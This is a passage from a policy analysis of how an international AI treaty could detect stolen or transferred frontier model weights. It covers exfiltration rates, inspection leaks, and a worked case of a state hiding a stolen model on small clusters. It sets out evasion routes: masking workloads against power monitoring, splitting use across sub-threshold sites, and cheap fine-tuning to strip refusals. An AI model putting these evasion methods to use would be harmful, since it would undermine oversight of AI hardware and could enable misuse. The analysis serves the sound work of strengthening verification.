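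Slowing a theft gives the developer time to respond, and a model that takes years to steal may be obsolete by the time the copy is complete. According to Rinberg and colleagues, Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to protect its weights. But a thief willing to accept a less precise copy could round the weights from 16 bits to 4, which would cut every transfer time in the table to a quarter.

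The interconnect limits that Scher and Thiergart proposed for separating training from inference would have a similar effect. At one megabit per second, the hypothetical model would take more than 18 days to leave a pod. But if 100 pods each held a copy and sent a different part, the whole file could leave in under four and a half hours. A treaty that relied on these limits to prevent theft would also have to cap each site's total outgoing data.

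### Routes that these methods do not watch

Output checking covers only one way data can leave one kind of server. A limit on outgoing data covers more, but only on connections where someone has installed it.

| Route | Output checking | Limit on outgoing data | Who might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder sends weights out in a server's answers | Can detect it unless it is very slow | Slows it | The thief's side |
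| An intruder copies the file over another connection | Does not cover it | Slows it if the limit includes that connection | The thief's side |
| An intruder copies a backup | Does not cover it | Slows it if the limit includes the backup site | The thief's side |
| An employee carries out a drive | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | The employee, perhaps colleagues |
| The developer hands over a copy | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Staff on both sides |
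| A state that already has a copy passes it on | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Staff on both sides |

Both defences assume that the developer wants to stop the leak. A developer that wants to transfer the model controls the logs, the seeds and the checking server, and can also send the weights on a drive. Inspectors could take over the checks at declared sites, but the developer could still use a copy stored somewhere else.

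When a supplier transfers a model willingly, a legal prohibition may be more useful than another sensor. Scher suggests regulations and international norms on releasing the weights of models that can automate AI research. In the closest precedent Scher finds, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. A similar rule for weights would give inspectors grounds to act on a tip, as would a ban on holding stolen models, but it wouldn't reveal a secret transfer.

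Even when a developer detects a theft, inspectors may never hear of it, because the MIRI draft does not require the developer to report it. A duty to report suspected thefts to the CTB in confidence could easily be added. The report might not identify the thief, but inspectors would at least know which model to look for.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed these layers to reveal violations involving large-scale computing, but the layers are also useful for detecting a stolen or transferred model, because someone always knows about the acquisition, however it happened. An engineer who has seen a stolen model can report it even if it runs on three chips.

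They say it is unclear how well all three work. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews on how well they lie.

Insiders are less likely to expose an acquired model than a secret training project, because fewer people need to know about it. If each person who knows about a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a secret training project with 500 staff would have a 99% chance of exposure within the year. A group of ten running a stolen model would have less than a 10% chance. The 1% figure is invented, and a state could lower the real chance by choosing ten people it trusts. The odds of exposure are somewhat higher for a secret transfer between two states, because it involves people on both sides.

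Better incentives could raise the reporting rate. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. It does not offer money, because other states might see payment as a bribe to betray one's country. An engineer deciding whether to expose a government's stolen model would probably care more about asylum than money.

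The draft's interviews are less promising. Article IX covers people who have worked on restricted research or in neighbouring fields, and the engineers who run a stolen model may have done neither. It also lets the researcher's government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that government stole the model, a researcher who reported the theft would have to do so in front of its officials.

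Scher proposes more research into lie detection, which could make interviews more informative. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. At best, a suspicious result would be a reason to investigate further. Scher also suggests sting operations against researchers and chip owners who are willing to help a secret project. Investigators could also use stings to find employees willing to sell model weights.

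National intelligence agencies probably have the best chance of discovering a transfer between governments, which may leave traces in messages, payments and travel. Scher expects intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to be the most effective ways to find covert projects in general. Nuclear inspections are a good precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has used intelligence from member states about undeclared activities in Iran and North Korea. But its inspectors could look for buildings and nuclear material, while inspectors following up a tip about a stolen file would have much less to find.

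The accusing state may also refuse to reveal its source, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries find intelligence hard to verify. Even an unproven tip can be useful, because if it named a declared site, inspectors could re-run far more of that site's answers than usual.

### How inspections could leak a model

Verification can also create a new route for theft. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a party that conducts a monitored training run must give the CTB copies of the model on request, including the finished version.

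Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. This risk extends to frontier models despite the low training limits, because a party that wants to post-train an older frontier model with more than 10²² FLOP has to report the run. The run may be small, but the resulting file contains the whole frontier model. A developer could therefore keep such a model from the CTB only by limiting how much post-training it does.

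The draft offers some protection by banning inspectors from removing data and parties from gaining access to each other's models. CTB staff must also examine training data under supervision, with a log of who has seen what and protection against copying. After testing a model, the CTB may give the parties a summary of the results.

These rules protect the weights at the developer's site better than the copies that leave it. An inspector can't carry out a drive, but the CTB can request the same weights and test them at its own facility. That facility could end up holding models from several rival countries, which would make it an attractive target. The draft calls for "robust security practices" at the CTB but does not define them.

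The draft also seems to contradict itself about who may see a model's weights. Article X requires the CTB to pass all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, that could include weights, which would violate the rule that parties get no access to each other's models. Scher and colleagues probably meant reports and monitoring data, since those are the examples they list. Negotiators should explicitly exclude weights, code and training data.

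The technical solution is to avoid giving inspectors a copy of the model. Baker and colleagues make confidentiality a basic requirement of their system, especially for models, data and code. They want parties to use technology that checks a claim without exposing the information behind it, and to examine every tap and sensor thoroughly before installing it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest letting their checking server send out only its decisions. If a test computer sent out 10,000 pass-or-fail results a day, at one bit each, leaking the hypothetical model that way would take more than 400,000 years.

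A treaty could apply the same principle by having the CTB test models on isolated computers at the developer's own site. Inspectors would then have no copy to compare with a model they later suspected of being stolen. The developer could keep a sealed copy for this comparison and give the CTB only its hash, so that the developer could not substitute another file later. A developer that wanted to prove a theft would have reason to produce the copy, but one that had secretly supplied the model might refuse, so the treaty would have to treat refusal as a violation.

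## A worked case: a party to the draft agreement holds stolen frontier weights

Suppose the safeguards against theft have failed, and a party to the MIRI draft holds a copy of a rival's frontier model. What happens next depends mostly on where the party runs it. The case rests on these assumptions:

- The model has one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same proportions.
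- A developer in another country trained the model before the agreement took effect, and it is not ASI.
- The party has the finished weights and suitable software, but no training transcript. The developer has not registered a fingerprint.
- The agreement is fully in force, with every limit as drafted.
- The party uses H100s, which have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, unless the text names another chip.

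The figures below are calculations from these assumptions, not measurements, except where the text names a source.

### Fitting the model under the 16-chip limit

The weights take up 1,000 GB, and 16 H100s, the largest set of chips that a party may keep outside declared sites, hold 1,280 GB. The model therefore fits, with 280 GB left for working data. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, supports this calculation. It lists 16 H800s as the smallest setup for Kimi K2 at this precision, and the H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same amount of memory.

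The draft is slightly unclear about whether it covers a set of exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Article II defines a covered cluster as one above 16, while Article V exempts sets below 16. A cautious party could use 15 chips, which would still hold the model with 200 GB to spare.

The working data is mainly a record of the text the model is processing. For a model built like Kimi K2, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token, so 210 GB would hold three million tokens. That is enough for 100 tasks of 30,000 tokens each and leaves 70 GB for the software's other needs.

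Memory also determines how fast the model writes. When many tasks run together, the chips have to read nearly all the weights to add one token to each task. Sixteen H100s can read about 54 terabytes per second, so they could do this at most 54 times a second. If they manage 20 in practice, the output is

100 tasks × 20 tokens per second = 2,000 tokens per second

or about 170 million tokens a day. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower. The assumed speed is fairly cautious, since NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* reports about 50 tokens per second for each user of a similar model on four newer chips.

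This would be far too little for a popular chatbot, but it could run 100 AI agents around the clock. An intelligence agency could use them to look for software flaws or read intercepted documents. The chips would draw about as much electricity as 16 American homes, based on Scher and colleagues' comparison for a single H100.

### A limit on speed does little to limit use

Generating 2,000 tokens per second takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, less than 1% of the theoretical maximum of 16 H100s. The draft sets its allowance by arithmetic speed and doesn't count memory, even though this use needs a lot of memory and little arithmetic speed.

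A party can therefore run more copies, or a larger model, by choosing chips with more memory for their speed:

| Chip | Number within the allowance | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| H20 | 107 | 10,272 GB |

The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. The H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules on China. Each counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents but has 96 GB of memory, so for the same number of H100-equivalents, a party with H20s could keep eight times as much memory outside declared sites as one with H100s.

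Storing the weights less precisely also saves memory. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest setup for a trillion-weight model at four bits per weight, so 16 H200s could run two copies.

The allowance does begin to restrict the largest models. The file for Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, is about 1.56 terabytes, too big for the memory of 16 H100s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives a setup with 32 H200s, twice the allowance, although 16 would have enough memory for the weights. AMD ran the model on eight of its MI355X chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so eight would slightly exceed the allowance, but six would fall within it and have barely enough memory for the file.

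Article V doesn't limit how many small sites a country can have, though it forbids a party to create them by splitting up a covered cluster. If 50 government offices had each bought 16 chips independently, the party could run 5,000 agents on those chips without an obvious breach.

### Training the stolen model further

At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the post-training ban's threshold of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

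These times are too short for this model, because training needs much more memory than inference. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, which comes to 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s. With only 16 H100s, the party would probably have to use a lighter method such as LoRA.

That would still allow useful changes. Training with LoRA takes roughly 4 FLOP for each weight in use per token, so 100 million tokens of new examples would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of the monitoring threshold. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the job would take a little over two hours. Without anyone's permission, the party could teach the model in-house file formats or train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

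If the party continued the run past 10²² FLOP without reporting it, it would violate Articles IV and V. But the draft's inspectors do not monitor these chips, so they would depend on an informant or an intelligence agency to discover the run.

### Three places to run it

The party could also run the model at a declared site or build a large hidden site. The comparison below uses 1,000 H100s at the declared site and 10,000 at the hidden one.

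| | 16 chips, undeclared | 1,000 chips, declared | 10,000 chips, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 100 | About 6,000 | About 60,000 |
| Time to reach 10²³ FLOP | 73 days or more | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Is the site legal? | Yes | Yes | No (Article V) |
| Is the model recorded? | No | If the CTB requires records of workloads (Article VII) | Only if inspectors find the weights (Article X) |
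| Is the model flagged? | No | Only if the party misdescribes it | Probably not, although the site is |
| Is the model attributed? | No | No | No |

The estimates for the larger sites are probably low, because bigger clusters get more work out of each chip. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes running the model on 128 H200s, attributes this to more requests sharing each read of the weights.

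#### Below the limit

Neither the chip register nor the monitoring under Article VII covers these chips. Sales records might show that someone bought them, but not what the chips run. A whistleblower could reveal the theft, but inspectors would have no breach to act on.

#### At a declared site

If the CTB uses its power under Article VII to require parties to declare their workloads, the records will include the stolen model. But the party can truthfully say that it is running a model from before the agreement, which is allowed. Article XIII lets the CTB test only models that a party has trained or post-trained under the agreement, so it gives the CTB no reason to examine this one.

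The party could instead leave the model out of its declarations and hope that its chip use looks normal. Inspectors with only a power meter would probably miss it. Kimpson and colleagues found that a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity. They measured older A100 chips, but if the same share held here, the party could hide 25 copies of the model, or three under the restrictions most favourable to inspectors.

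Post-training above 10²² FLOP would attract much more attention, because the party would have to ask inspectors for approval. A party that wanted to keep the theft secret would avoid asking.

#### At a large hidden site

The hidden site is illegal whatever it runs, but inspectors might not find it if a state is actively hiding it, as Koopmanschap and Barten concluded.

Being caught could be dangerous. Article XII allows countries to take "protective actions" against a party if they have credible evidence that it is trying to develop or deploy ASI in violation of the agreement. These actions include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A rival that found 10,000 hidden chips might well conclude that the party was trying to develop ASI.

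If the party erases the stolen weights before inspectors arrive, it also destroys its best evidence that the site was only running a model, not training one. Admitting the theft might be safer, because the draft forbids large training runs but not theft. Inspectors would then learn where the model came from through the confession rather than their instruments.

### Changing one rule at a time

Each of the following changes leaves the rest of the draft as it is.

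| Added rule | 16 chips, undeclared | 1,000 chips, declared | 10,000 chips, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Model still fits | No change | No change |
| Training transcripts for all weights | No change | Flagged, unless old models are exempt | No change unless inspectors find the weights |
| List of approved models | No change | Flagged if the model is not on the list | No change unless inspectors find the weights |

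#### A memory limit

The memory limit that MIRI proposed in April 2026 equals the memory of 16 H100s, so it wouldn't affect the basic case. It would close the loophole for other chips by reducing the allowance from 16 to nine H200s and from 107 to 13 H20s.

The limit would have to be much lower to exclude the model altogether. Halving it to 640 GB would exclude the one-byte version but not a four-bit version, which needs only about 500 GB for its weights. A limit of 480 GB, or six H100s, would exclude both versions unless the party moved some of the weights into ordinary computer memory, which is much slower. Inspectors would then have to find clusters of seven chips, which would be even harder than finding clusters of 17.

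#### Transcripts for all weights

If the agreement required a training transcript for every model run on a monitored chip, the stolen model would fail this check at the declared site, but so would many old models in legitimate use.

One solution is to have parties register their existing models within the 120 days they already have for registering chips. Inspectors could then flag any model that has neither a transcript nor an entry in the register. The party could try to register the stolen model before the deadline, perhaps under a false name, but it would have to give inspectors a description of the model, which its original developer might later recognise.

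#### A list of approved models

An approved-model list would have a similar effect, and inspectors could enforce it with the exact re-execution described in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. If the list also included weights or robust fingerprints from developers, inspectors could trace the stolen model to its developer as well as flag it.

Inspectors need a complete record of the work done in a data center to choose which parts to re-run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that would produce this record from the traffic between the data center's clusters and the outside world, but it deliberately excludes undeclared chips.

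None of the three changes would let inspectors detect the model running on 16 H100s, and the last two would give the party more reason to run it that way, because declared sites would become riskier. The changes could still help if the treaty banned unlisted models on all AI chips and classed a breach as a dangerous AI activity. A tip about a server room with 16 chips could then justify a challenge inspection.

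### How much undetected use is acceptable

A treaty that cannot detect 100 agents may still be worth having. Governments faced a similar question in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The two countries failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

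The MIRI draft makes a similar compromise by leaving small clusters unmonitored. Unlike an underground test, whose signal a distant instrument might pick up, a small AI cluster may produce no signal that outsiders can distinguish from an office's.

Daley also warns that the access needed for more assurance can expose secrets, so more assurance is not always better. Protecting those secrets leaves uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. For example, a register of model weights would help inspectors trace stolen models but would also attract thieves.

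*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises against planning verification around the worst case. It describes the core purpose of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The agency does not have to account for every gram. It sets a significant quantity of plutonium at eight kilograms, roughly what a country might need for a first bomb.

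An AI treaty could define a significant quantity of computing in the same way. If negotiators set it at 1,000 H100-equivalents running for one month, a party would need more than 60 clusters of 16 to reach it. The inspectorate could then concentrate on large sites and on signs that someone was coordinating many small ones.

This would be sensible for harms that grow with the amount of use, such as mass surveillance or a large research program. It would be much less suitable for a model that could provide one decisive answer, such as a workable design for a biological weapon. Almost no undetected use of such a model is acceptable, and no proposed inspection system comes close to ruling out undetected use. The treaty would have to concentrate on preventing theft of the weights.

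### What the theft does to the time left to respond

A stolen model also changes how quickly a party could pull ahead if it broke the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas spread more slowly as the gap closes, so a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier.

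Gan uses "response window" to mean the time available to discover the cheating and respond. The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips. If computing capacity doubles every six months, it falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The MIRI draft could slow this decline, because Article VI lets the Executive Council cap chip production.

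In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring as long as the window is at least 6.89 months. The window stays that long until month 18.9. The payoffs behind these figures are illustrative, not estimates.

The example also shows that monitoring can deter cheating without catching most attempts. At the start, it has to catch a secret advance only 32% of the time to make cheating unattractive, so 68% of attempts would still succeed. Reducing that to 10% would require six times as much monitoring by Gan's formula, more than three times what governments would be willing to pay for. With the most monitoring they would pay for, about half of all attempts would still succeed.

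Gan does not model theft, but does consider two countries of equal capability, which is roughly where a theft would leave them. If merely passing the frozen frontier is decisive, the window disappears, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. If a cheater needs a further lead to win, some time remains. For a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, Gan's equations give

window in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12) / r)

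where d is the number of months since the pause began and r is the cheater's research speed as a share of the leader's at the same capability and date. Gan's own results for equal countries use r = 1. The last row below applies the equations to a thief that keeps the slower research program of Gan's follower, for which r is about 0.13.

| Situation | Window at month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
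| No theft, follower six months behind | 12 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| After theft, if passing the frontier is decisive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After theft, 12-month lead needed, equal research speed | 12 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| After theft, 12-month lead needed, slower research | 37 | 27 | 18 |

The range is wide because stolen weights give a country the leader's current model but not the leader's staff or chips. A country with a weak research program could not build a 12-month lead before Gan's 36-month pause ended. A country with a research program as strong as the leader's could build that lead in less than four months if it started at month 24.

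The 16-chip site matters less here than it did for espionage or cyberattacks, because moving well beyond the frontier would take far more computing power. The thief would have to misuse declared chips or build a large hidden site. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of detecting either, but they would lack the warning they might have had if the thief had needed to catch up first.

The leader may not know it has lost this warning. If it never discovers the theft, it will keep setting its monitoring as if its rival were six months behind. If it learns of the theft at month 12 and faces an equally capable research program, the window is 7.0 months instead of 8.6, and deterrence takes about 23% more monitoring. In Gan's example, the countries would pay for this increased monitoring for only about two more weeks, until month 12.4. Prompt reporting of thefts would at least give them a chance to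 negotiate cheaper monitoring or a cap on new chips before the agreement failed.
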